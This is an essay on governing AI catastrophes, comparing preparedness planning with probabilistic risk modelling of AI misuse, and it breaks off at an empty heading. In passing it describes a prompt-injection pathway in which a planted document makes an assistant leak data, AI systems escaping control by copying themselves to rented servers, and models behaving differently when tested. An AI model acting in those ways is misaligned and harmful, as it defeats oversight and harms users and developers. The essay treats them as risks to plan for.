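# Preparedness and prediction in the governance of AI catastrophes

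## What preparedness means and where it came from

Preparedness means building, before a harmful event, the ability to detect it, respond to it and recover from it. A city can prepare for a flood by storing sandbags, rehearsing an evacuation and keeping a list of nurses who can take extra shifts, all without knowing how likely a flood is in any given year. Governments developed the approach for nuclear war and later extended it to hurricanes, terrorism and pandemics. Some officials and researchers now want to extend it to catastrophes that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause.

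The main alternative is probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts trace the paths that lead to a harm and give each path a probability and a severity. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, a single figure that governments can use to compare dangers and decide how much to spend on each. Many fields combine the two approaches, but risk assessment is hard to use where nobody can supply believable probabilities. People disagree about whether AI catastrophe is such a case, with some wanting governments to estimate the danger and others wanting them to prepare for it regardless.

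### What counts as an AI catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk and applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a human closely directs using an AI model therefore seems to fall outside the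 definition, although the Legislature's findings name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers. The law requires that the risk be "foreseeable and material" but gives no figure for its probability.

Chinese disaster planning leads to much the same threshold. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which fits the most severe tier of China's plan for natural-disaster relief. (An earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*.) They point out that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Thresholds of this size cover very different events, from a chemical plant explosion that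 injures fifty people to human extinction, which some writers on AI have in mind. A response that suits the explosion may be useless against anything much larger.

Most of the discussion concerns misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person or group uses an AI system to do harm, for example to make a pathogen or to break into the computers that run a power grid. In loss of control, an AI system acts outside human control, and regaining control is hard or impossible. Zhang and colleagues imagine a system that evades its creators, acquires resources and copies itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by severity. Its mildest grade, "deviation", covers harm below the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that responders could still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great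 cost.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

An insurer can price fire policies without knowing which houses will burn. Suppose it covers 100,000 houses, and long experience shows that one in 500 catches fire each year. It should expect about 200 fires a year, and if the fires are independent, the number will fall between 172 and 228 in roughly 19 years out of 20. The insurer charges each household its share of the expected losses, plus a margin. This method depends on a long record of frequent, similar events, roughly stable conditions, and losses that do not arrive all at once.

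If a disaster has not happened in twenty years of observation, that record is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with any yearly probability from zero to about 14 per cent. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, its expected harm is between zero and $140 million a year, a range too wide to help much in setting a budget. Even that range holds only if the next year resembles the last twenty, which is a poor assumption for a technology that changes every few months.

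The fire insurer faces risk in the strict sense. The geographer Ben Anderson, in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010), takes this sense from the economist Frank Knight, for whom risk was "calculable uncertainty". Analysts calculate it from how often events happened in the past and how much harm they did. Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would produce them. It can persist even when every expert has an estimate, if the estimates are far apart and no available evidence requires any of the experts to revise theirs.

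Andrew Lakoff, a sociologist, built a thesis on this difference. Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, argues that preparedness becomes the salient approach when a threat reaches the limits of insurance, that is, for events "whose probability is not calculable but whose consequences could be catastrophic". An essay that Lakoff wrote for the SSRC, the Social Science Research Council, after Hurricane Katrina fills in the background. Public health and social insurance rest on counting: officials record births, illnesses and accidents across a whole population for a long time, find stable rates and act on them with pensions, sewers or safety rules. National security rests on defending a territory against enemies, and its planners have always had to think about attacks that nobody has yet made. Preparedness grew where civil defence, a branch of national security, met the management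 of natural disasters. (Lakoff was no advocate: the essay warns that a government asking only whether it is prepared will overlook poverty and other lasting conditions that turn a disaster into a catastrophe.)

The limit of insurance can move, however. Insurers now sell cover against hurricanes, terrorism and epidemics with the help of catastrophe models, which generate many imaginary disasters and estimate the losses across them. Anderson describes a model from the firm Risk Management Solutions that produces about 2,000 possible pandemics, each with its own infectiousness, lethality, place of outbreak and countermeasures. Stephen Collier's *Enacting catastrophe* (2008) traces this reasoning from nuclear planning in the late 1940s through models of natural hazards to the assessment of terrorism risk. Experts have thus repeatedly extended calculation to risks that once seemed incalculable.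 But the 2,000 pandemics draw on measurements from real ones, and modellers have no comparable record of past AI catastrophes.

### From nuclear war to all hazards

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, needed a way to plan for thermonuclear war without any record of past ones. American doctrine held that deterrence would work only if the enemy believed that the United States had made concrete plans to fight a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards. Kahn used scenarios, in which planners wrote out a course of events, played it through as a simulation and noted where the country's arrangements failed. A scenario is useful for the weaknesses it reveals and does not forecast what will happen.

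Civil defence brought such planning to the public. Thomas, Shelton and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Defense in the 21st Century*, recall Bert the Turtle, the cartoon character who taught Americans to "Duck and Cover", and the campaigns that told them where to find fallout shelters. Collier and Lakoff (2008), in *Distributed preparedness*, trace a framework for organising domestic security to these early Cold War programmes. In an article for the magazine *Limn*, they also recount that after the first Soviet hydrogen-bomb tests, defence strategists called evacuation, emergency response and the restoration of city services obsolete because a surprise thermonuclear attack would overwhelm them. People now raise a similar objection to preparing for a loss of control over AI.

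A separate profession, emergency management, had meanwhile developed around natural disasters. It began in the 1930s with federal programmes against floods and fires, and by the 1970s it also dealt with toxic spills and nuclear accidents. Its planners worked largely at state and local level and lacked the military chain of command of civil defence, but they borrowed its use of scenarios and simulations. The Carter administration joined the two fields in 1979 when it founded the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) on the principle of all-hazards planning. This principle holds that earthquakes, floods, industrial accidents and enemy attacks create many of the same needs, such as early warning, coordination among agencies, public communication and an orderly recovery. An agency that builds these functions once can use them in any disaster, so it relies less on estimates of which disaster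 is most likely.

The balance between preparing for war and preparing for natural disasters kept shifting. According to *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War*, FEMA's director in the 1990s, James Lee Witt, reorganised it under an 18-page plan that did not mention civil defence, and "all hazards" came to mean natural disasters. In 1994 Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act of 1950. After the attacks of September 2001, the government moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security and shifted the agency's focus to terrorism.

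The department then worked with 15 National Planning Scenarios, including an anthrax attack, an influenza pandemic, a nuclear detonation and a major earthquake. According to Lakoff's SSRC essay, officials chose them for plausibility and catastrophic scale. They derived critical tasks from each scenario and planned to assign each task to a particular agency or organisation. The department described the scenarios as the foundation of a "risk-based approach", though plausibility is a much weaker test than probability, since an event only has to be possible to pass it. The list leaned towards terrorism, but Scenario 10 was a major hurricane. Officials summarised the scenarios in 2004, the year before Katrina struck New Orleans.

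A presidential directive renewed all-hazards planning as official US doctrine in 2011, but the present administration has turned against it. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), an executive order issued in March, told officials to revise national policy to "move away from an all-hazards approach", and ordered a National Risk Register to quantify natural and malign risks to infrastructure. In June 2026 the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) said that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility", cited the rising cost of disasters to taxpayers, and asked for realistic assessments in place of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Both documents clearly favour calculation over the tradition that Kahn began, but neither contains a method for quantifying a danger that has no historical record. Thomas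 and colleagues instead criticise the all-hazards framework because it includes no distinct planning scenario for a military attack by another state, the threat that civil defence was created to address.

### The move into public health

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new strain of influenza, and experts urged the government to immunise the entire US population before the next flu season, at an estimated cost of $135 million. Public health officials had long used statistics to judge vaccines, weighing the probability of an outbreak against the probability of side effects. Collier and Lakoff observe in *The Problem of Securing Health* that the authorities in 1976 had no established way to manage a future event of unknown likelihood and consequence.

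In 2005, when the US government was worried about bird flu, President Bush conceded that scientists could not tell where or when the next pandemic would strike or how severe it would be. Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act the following year. Fear of bioterrorism had already done much to make preparedness a federal priority, and annual federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from about $295 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005. *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared* (Lakoff, 2008) describes how officials adopted techniques from the military and civil defence and came to treat infectious disease as a matter of preparedness as well as prevention.

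The new techniques sometimes conflicted with how the people who had to use them made decisions. In 2002 and 2003 the government planned to vaccinate up to ten million first responders against smallpox, in case of an attack. The expert committee on vaccination weighed costs against benefits. It knew the vaccine could kill but had no estimate of how likely an attack was, so it could not make a credible recommendation. Many hospital staff doubted that an attack was likely and were unwilling to take the vaccine's known risk for an uncertain benefit. Others blame the programme's failure on poor execution, but Collier and Lakoff attribute it largely to this conflict. If they are right, preparing without probabilities is easiest when the preparation is harmless, as spare hospital beds are, and much harder when it exposes people to danger.

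### The techniques

The same handful of tools recurs whatever the disaster:

- Early warning, such as a health department's watch on sales of over-the-counter medicines, which may jump before doctors have diagnosed an outbreak.
- Scenarios, such as a written account of an anthrax attack on a city, hour by hour, from which planners work out how many doses of antibiotic they would need.
- Exercises, such as a fire brigade's rehearsal of a rescue from a tunnel.
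- Coordinated plans, such as an evacuation plan that states which agency closes the roads and which one provides the buses.
- Surge capacity, such as a hospital's arrangement to open extra beds and call in retired nurses.
- Readiness measures, such as a count of the days that a stockpile of medicine would last.

Each tool depends on the others. National security planners wanted the system that monitors medicine sales to be sensitive enough to catch any unusual pattern. Local health officials replied that they lacked the staff to investigate so many alarms, most of them false. One of the system's early developers complained that 80 per cent of the nation was covered but "we really have nothing covered".

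Exercises vary in cost and realism. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their decisions as an organiser feeds them news. A drill tests a single task, such as evacuating a building. A functional exercise puts staff in their real command centres and sends them simulated messages, while crews and vehicles stay where they are. A full-scale exercise sends out the crews as well. The best-known tabletop exercise is Dark Winter, held in June 2001, whose scenario began with smallpox releases at shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta. Twelve former senior officials played the National Security Council, and working journalists questioned them at a mock press conference. Lakoff finds that such exercises have two functions: they reveal gaps in the response, and they create a sense of urgency although nothing has happened. Dark Winter did both. It persuaded officials that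 the United States was highly vulnerable and helped to bring about the smallpox vaccination programme. The urgency calls for some caution, because a vivid exercise can strongly influence officials without showing them how likely the attack is. Some countries nevertheless require exercises. *The myth of preparedness*, an article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, notes that British law obliges emergency responders to hold them regularly.

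### Precaution, pre-emption and the use of the word in AI

Anderson distinguishes preparedness from precaution and pre-emption, two other ways of acting on a feared future, by when people step in. Precaution, such as a moratorium on a new technology, starts once somebody has identified a threat, even if the science is unsettled, and aims to halt it before the damage becomes irreversible. Pre-emption starts before the threat has taken definite form and tries to change the conditions from which it might emerge. Anderson's main example is the 2003 Iraq war, which also shows how pre-emptive action sets off events of its own and may create new threats. Preparedness applies after the event has begun and aims to keep its effects from spreading. British cities, for instance, have designated rest centres and emergency medical centres for people caught in a disaster, and businesses there keep back-up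 communications in anonymous industrial units. For AI, a ban on training models above a certain size would be precaution, and a team that can disconnect a runaway system and restore the services it has damaged would be preparedness.

Writers on AI do not keep to this usage. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, stays fairly close to it, using the term to mean the ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats from AI, on the model of counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. Zhang and colleagues use the same phrase for measures that make an emergency less likely. In their comparison, they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes.

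Despite its name, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework belongs with measures that prevent harm, such as building codes. It is mainly a policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities before release (things a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon) and deciding what safeguards the company must put in place first. If the tests miss something, somebody still has to warn the public, shut the system down and treat the injured. Those are the jobs a civil defence planner would have meant by "preparedness".

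## The case for estimating probabilities

Tests like those in OpenAI's framework measure what a model can do. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how often they try, how well their targets defend themselves and how much harm a successful attack does. Advocates of probabilistic risk assessment want developers and governments to estimate each of these and combine them into a figure for the risk. They concede that the first figures will be poor. But people who decide whether to release a model, or how tightly to guard it, already rely on assumptions about what is likely, and others can check those assumptions only if someone writes them down.

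### What an estimate is for

Many AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt specified safeguards if a model proves to have a given dangerous capability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that a company that never measures the risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. A filter might block 90 per cent of requests for help with hacking. But if serious criminals reword their requests until one gets through, losses from hacking may hardly fall, and the company's capability tests would not reveal this.

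Estimates also let governments compare AI risks with each other and with better-studied risks in other fields, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). A government with money for only one programme might have to choose between screening orders for synthetic DNA and protecting hospital computers. Without estimates of what each would prevent, it may well fund the programme against whichever danger its officials last saw in a vivid exercise such as Dark Winter.

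Justifying a limit also requires an estimate. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Nobody can test a new airliner for that long, so engineers have to calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts and the ways they can fail together. This calculation does not require a record of past crashes of the same aircraft.

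Finally, numerical predictions are easier to check. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to refute, but if an analyst predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay level, the analysis clearly needs a review. Murray and colleagues expect such corrections to improve the estimates over time, and they expect numbers to help experts identify exactly where they disagree.

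### Fault trees and event trees

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Serious reactor accidents were too rare for analysts to estimate their probability by counting past cases, so the analysts broke them down into smaller failures that engineers could observe, gave each a probability and combined the results.

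An event tree traces what could follow a first mishap, branching wherever a safety system either works or fails. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation. Emergency cooling fails after one burst in 100, and the core then melts. The containment building fails to hold the radiation in one meltdown in ten. Multiplying along the worst branch gives one large release in a million years of operation. A meltdown in which the building holds is nine times as likely, and it leaves an expensive wreck but few or no casualties.

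A fault tree can supply the figure of one in 100 for the emergency cooling. Analysts start from the failure that concerns them and work backwards to its causes, joining them with "and" where all must happen and "or" where any one is enough. Suppose the cooling system has two pumps, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing when needed, and one power supply with a 0.75 per cent chance. Cooling fails if both pumps fail (5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent) or if the power fails. The total is almost exactly 1 per cent.

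The tree also shows where to spend money. A third pump would lower the chance of failure only to about 0.76 per cent, because the power supply would still account for most of the remaining risk. A second, independent power supply would lower it to about 0.26 per cent. An engineer who knew only that pumps fail more often than power supplies might have bought a third pump. These figures assume that the parts fail independently. If one flood would disable both pumps, the second pump adds much less safety than the tree suggests.

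### Fitting the method to AI

An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and look up how often each one fails. Modern AI systems have no such parts, and their behaviour changes with retraining and new releases. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, April 2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their framework therefore changes how assessors look for hazards, trace them to harm and express the result.

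The search for hazards starts from four aspects of the system and its surroundings:

- Capabilities, such as planning or writing code.
- Domain knowledge, such as expertise in biochemistry.
- Affordances, meaning what the system can reach and use, such as the internet or a company's private files.
- Impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems that might suffer.

Assessors consider one aspect of the system at a time. For knowledge of biology, for example, they suppose that the system knows as much as it plausibly could, hold everything else fixed and look for harms that become possible. These include harms from competence, such as planning an effective attack on infrastructure, and from incompetence, such as misjudging cause and effect while helping to run a nuclear plant. More thorough assessments also cover pairs of aspects, since a skill that is harmless alone may be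 dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network.

Assessors next trace a pathway from each hazard to a harm. In one of the framework's examples, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in the store that an AI assistant uses to answer questions. The assistant later retrieves the document while handling a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. Assessors can follow this chain forwards, as in an event tree, or work backwards from the leak to the conditions that allowed it, as in a fault tree. Working in both directions may reveal a pathway that either direction alone would miss.

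Wisakanto and colleagues then ask for bands instead of exact probabilities, because an exact figure for an unprecedented event would suggest more precision than anyone has. The lowest of the six severity bands starts at one death (for example, a bad multi-car crash), and the highest starts at 500 million deaths (a third world war). California's $1 billion threshold falls in the second-lowest band, alongside a plane crash. Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten.

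To place a scenario in a likelihood band, assessors estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has some dangerous capability, a 10 per cent chance that somebody then misuses it and a 10 per cent chance that the misuse causes harm, the overall probability is one in 200, which falls in the band from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A table converts each pair of severity and likelihood bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors must also record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong.

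Bands reflect how little assessors know, but they make estimates somewhat less useful. A safeguard that halved the risk in this example, from one in 200 to one in 400, would leave the scenario in the same band. A scenario in that likelihood band and the second severity band could have an expected toll of anywhere from 0.02 to seven deaths. The framework is also designed to err towards caution. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the team keeps the highest estimate, and the headline score is the highest risk level of any scenario. A system with one scenario at level 6 therefore gets the same headline score as a system with forty, although a separate table counts the scenarios.

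Wisakanto and colleagues accept less depth to gain breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. When they published the framework, its spreadsheet tool was an early version still in initial user testing. Reviewers from high-risk industries had praised the approach, but their praise is weaker evidence than completed assessments that other teams had repeated with similar results.

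### Multiplying four factors

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, aims to express risk in dollars. Its method, published in December 2025, estimates the yearly damage from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

In a hypothetical crime, 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success. That gives 20 successful attacks and $10 million of expected damage a year. If AI attracts 20 more attackers, lets every attacker make 15 attempts, and raises the success rate to 3 per cent and the damage per success to $600,000, there are 54 successful attacks and $32.4 million of expected damage. No factor has risen by more than half, but expected damage has more than tripled. A test of the AI model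 that measured only its effect on the success rate would miss most of the increase.

A safeguard that brought the success rate back to 2 per cent would save $10.8 million a year. It would be well worth buying at $3 million a year, but at $15 million the money would be better spent elsewhere if this crime were the only concern.

Errors multiply in the same way. If every factor in the AI case is twice its true value, the total is 16 times too high and the real damage is about $2 million. If every factor is half its true value, the real damage is about $518 million. Independent errors will partly cancel, so a typical range might run from about $8 million to $130 million. That range is still too wide to show whether the $15 million safeguard is worth its cost.

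An estimate of the proportional increase due to AI can be more reliable than an estimate of the total damage. If the damage per attack is half of what the analyst assumed, both with and without AI, the totals fall to $16.2 million and $5 million, but their ratio does not change. An analyst can therefore be badly wrong about the total damage and still be roughly right that AI triples it. However, errors cancel only if they change both totals by the same factor, so misjudging what AI adds would still make the ratio wrong.

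### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI tried the method on nine kinds of cyberattack. In one of them, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small company through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The steps were as follows:

1. Choose the scenarios. The team combined types of attacker, target and method, then discarded duplicates and unrealistic cases, such as amateur hackers sabotaging critical infrastructure.
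2. Build a model of each. It has the four factors, and the chance of success breaks down further into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The attacker has to succeed at every stage.
3. Estimate the damage without AI. For the ransomware gangs, the team's best guesses were ten gangs, 200 attempts each per year, a 6.4 per cent chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage, or $102 million a year.
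4. Choose indicators of what AI can do. The team used two sets of test problems, Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Estimate what AI adds. Experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve a given test problem.
6. Combine the estimates. A computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies them and repeats this many thousands of times with different draws and experts. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the total.

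Even the historical part of the estimate relies heavily on judgement, as the figure of ten gangs shows. The team assumed that 700 crews rented ransomware from its makers, that about 200 of them were the right size, and that 40 per cent of those attacked companies of the right size. It then applied published figures for the share that both steal and encrypt data (40 per cent, from one of several conflicting sources) and the share of break-ins that exploit a software flaw (29 per cent). That left roughly ten gangs, with a plausible range from one to 40.

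Some of the links between test scores and crime are also weak. None of the tests measures skill at deceiving people or negotiating a ransom. The team used Cybench for the negotiation because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt its victim's files. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either test.

### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

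SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the model of ransomware against small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave a second set of answers.

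The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the test problems became harder, so it was widest for the most capable AI, where a forecast would be most useful. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every test problem.

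Because human experts are scarce and slow, the team also simulated five experts by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 different professional personas and asking each for estimates. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times that estimated by the simulated ones.

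The study is also circular in one respect, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates and its own Cybench score set the level of AI help that the study treated as current. Jackson and colleagues warn that this circularity may become a serious problem as models get better at recognising when people are evaluating them.

### What the nine models found

The nine scenarios range from amateurs who send phishing emails to a leading state that steals missile designs. In one that comes close to the catastrophes that concern legislators, a state-backed group opens the circuit breakers at about 30 large US substations at once, cutting power to a million customers and causing billions of dollars in losses.

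In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had no AI. The largest increase was in phishing. In some scenarios AI mainly led to more attacks, and in others it mainly made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. When the team assumed an AI that could solve every problem in both tests, the estimated damage rose further.

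The exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, where expected damage fell. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools would hinder or mislead such skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the estimation method. The simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, leaving out the rare, very costly attacks that pull an average up. These two results are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders expert hackers. The other seven also deserve caution, since human experts had estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario.

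For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' estimates with current AI ranged from $8.8 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, about 200 times as much. The real uncertainty is probably even larger, because the human experts gave wider ranges than the simulated ones.

The models leave out any improvement in defences and assume that attackers get past all of an AI company's safeguards, which raises the damage estimates. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and may miss rare disasters, which lowers the estimates. Each of the nine totals covers only a narrow type of attack, so their sum is not the world's total cyber risk.

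Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage. They think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to deal with first. Their caution is sensible, but it leaves the most developed attempt to put figures on AI misuse unable, for now, to provide the absolute figures that a legal limit would need.

The method would also be hard to extend to the worst catastrophes. SaferAI intends it for biological weapons and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but a baseline for ransomware can be built from records of past victims and payments. If no amateur has ever sabotaged a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the absolute number of future attempts with almost no evidence to go on. People disagree about whether anyone can estimate such things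 reliably.

### Limits in terms of expected harm

A limit on expected harm sets how much damage society will accept and lets the developer choose how to stay below it. In the invented example, AI adds $22.4 million a year to expected losses. If a regulator capped that addition at $15 million, the developer could comply with a safeguard that returned the success rate to 2 per cent, which would cut the addition to $11.6 million, or with any other safeguard that had the same effect. A limit on capabilities, by contrast, would apply equally whether the model had a thousand potential criminal users or none.

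The regulator would have to decide how to treat uncertainty, because the range of estimates is likely to include values on both sides of the limit. Using the central estimate would let through some AI systems that are too dangerous, and using the upper end would hold back some that are safe. Jackson and colleagues suggest that limits may require cautious, upper-end estimates, whereas choosing between safeguards may require only a rough idea of which helps more. They also observe that many current risk models give lower bounds, since they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A system that passes on such an estimate may still exceed the limit.

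Expected harm can also obscure the risk of a catastrophe. A certain loss of $10 million a year has the same expected harm as a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $10 billion, but few governments would treat them as equivalent. A limit can account for this by setting both a probability and an amount, such as no more than a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of damage above $1 billion. California's SB 53 sets only the amount.

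Some of the people who wrote the workshop paper had earlier proposed a different model for setting such limits. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The diagram includes both the attacker's abilities and the defences, and the output is the probability that a cyber threat crosses a set limit, which could then trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

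The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models both to model how systemic risks could lead to harm and to estimate those risks. The risks it names are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on which methods qualify. One company might fill in a table of broad risk bands while another runs thousands of simulations, and a regulator would struggle to compare the results.

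### What the method still lacks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its authors include Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, so the long list of gaps in the paper comes from people who want risk modelling to succeed.

The first gap is in the evidence. A test score can show that a model has a capability, but not how likely people are to use it or what would result. Developers can tune models to do well on a test, and models may behave differently when they detect one. Records of real incidents seldom show what part AI played. As criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, it will become harder to find out what they could have done without it. The participants wanted tests built around particular attack scenarios and a standard format for reporting results. They welcomed the simulated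 computer networks on which the UK's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking skills, because these are closer to real conditions.

The factors in a model also depend on one another, but most current models treat them as independent. Suppose that an attack has five stages and AI gives a novice an even chance at each. If the stages are independent, the novice succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If one underlying skill decides them all, a novice who passes the first stage will pass the rest, and the chance is 50 per cent. SaferAI reduces this problem by asking for the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before. But a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and experts would have trouble estimating every relationship. Some participants therefore doubted that more detailed models would be more accurate. The paper recommends running several simpler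 ones side by side, as weather forecasters do. A government can still use the results if the estimates of total damage differ but the same safeguard prevents most of the damage in every model.

Most models describe a fixed moment, although attackers and defenders adapt within weeks. The participants proposed keeping a register of each model's assumptions and the evidence for them, so that the people who maintain it can see which assumptions no longer hold. They preferred to update models after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new type of attack, rather than on set dates.

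Checking the risk models is even harder, because the AI catastrophes in question have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with records of floods. The paper suggests testing the parts of the models that can be tested. For instance, researchers can run a controlled trial in which they give some novices access to an AI model, withhold it from others and compare how many complete a hacking task. The result can confirm or correct one factor in a risk model, though it cannot show how many real criminals would try. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the conclusion, and concentrate their research on those.

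The remaining gaps concern institutions. Participants thought that an organisation that helps a developer build a risk model should not later audit it. They wanted developers to share general findings widely but to give details that might help an attacker only to trusted bodies. They also proposed legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have a remedy, and a neutral body to collect reports. As a precedent for this body, they cited the aviation reporting system that NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to report directly to their regulator.

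Some suggested an international panel, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to compare and summarise many independent models. The climate panel works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI developers would have strong commercial reasons to put the same pressure on an AI panel.

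## The case for preparing without probabilities

Suppose an AI model copies itself from its developer's computers to servers rented from a cloud company. Nobody can give a reliable probability for this, but an official can still work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it would have to consult and which law would let it order the cloud company to switch the servers off. If no such law exists, the official has found a gap without estimating a probability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same example to argue that governments can define what a response would need across many possible futures, but cannot accurately measure and compare the risks.

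The all-hazards principle also applies to AI. A government needs to be able to reach the right engineer at an AI company in the middle of the night whether criminals have stolen a model, a hospital network is under attack or a system has stopped obeying its operators. A response capability, meaning a specific thing that a government or company can do in an emergency, may therefore be worth having even if each emergency is unlikely. Likelihood still matters, since someone who thought it almost impossible that any of these emergencies would happen would have no reason to pay for the capability. But people who put the danger at one in ten and people who put it at one in a thousand might well agree on a cheap measure that helps in most of the cases they have in mind.

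### Predict-then-act and monitor-and-adapt

Probabilistic risk assessment is usually part of "predict-then-act" planning, in which analysts make a best estimate of the future from the evidence and then recommend the action that suits it. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) accept that this works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. When they aren't, they expect either gridlock, because the parties argue about the forecast instead of the solution, or overconfidence in a solution that fails when the future turns out differently.

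The alternative is "monitor-and-adapt", in which planners choose first steps that would do acceptably well in many futures, decide in advance what to watch, and change course as evidence comes in. Dutch flood planners and US defence planners already work this way.

Mengesha and colleagues give a British example of what can go wrong with prediction. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people who spread the disease without symptoms, as many did with Covid-19. Since the register had roughly the right kind of disaster at the top, the example counts against preparing for one narrow scenario at least as much as against ranking risks. A more direct problem for AI is that the UK's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000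 a year, so a guess about likelihood can leave a new kind of danger off the list.

If-then commitments partly avoid the problem because they do not depend on a forecast of when a model will become dangerous. But developers publish different thresholds, outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one, and the commitments cover only what the developer will do. A government still has to decide in advance which of its officials would act and with what authority.

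### Robust decision making

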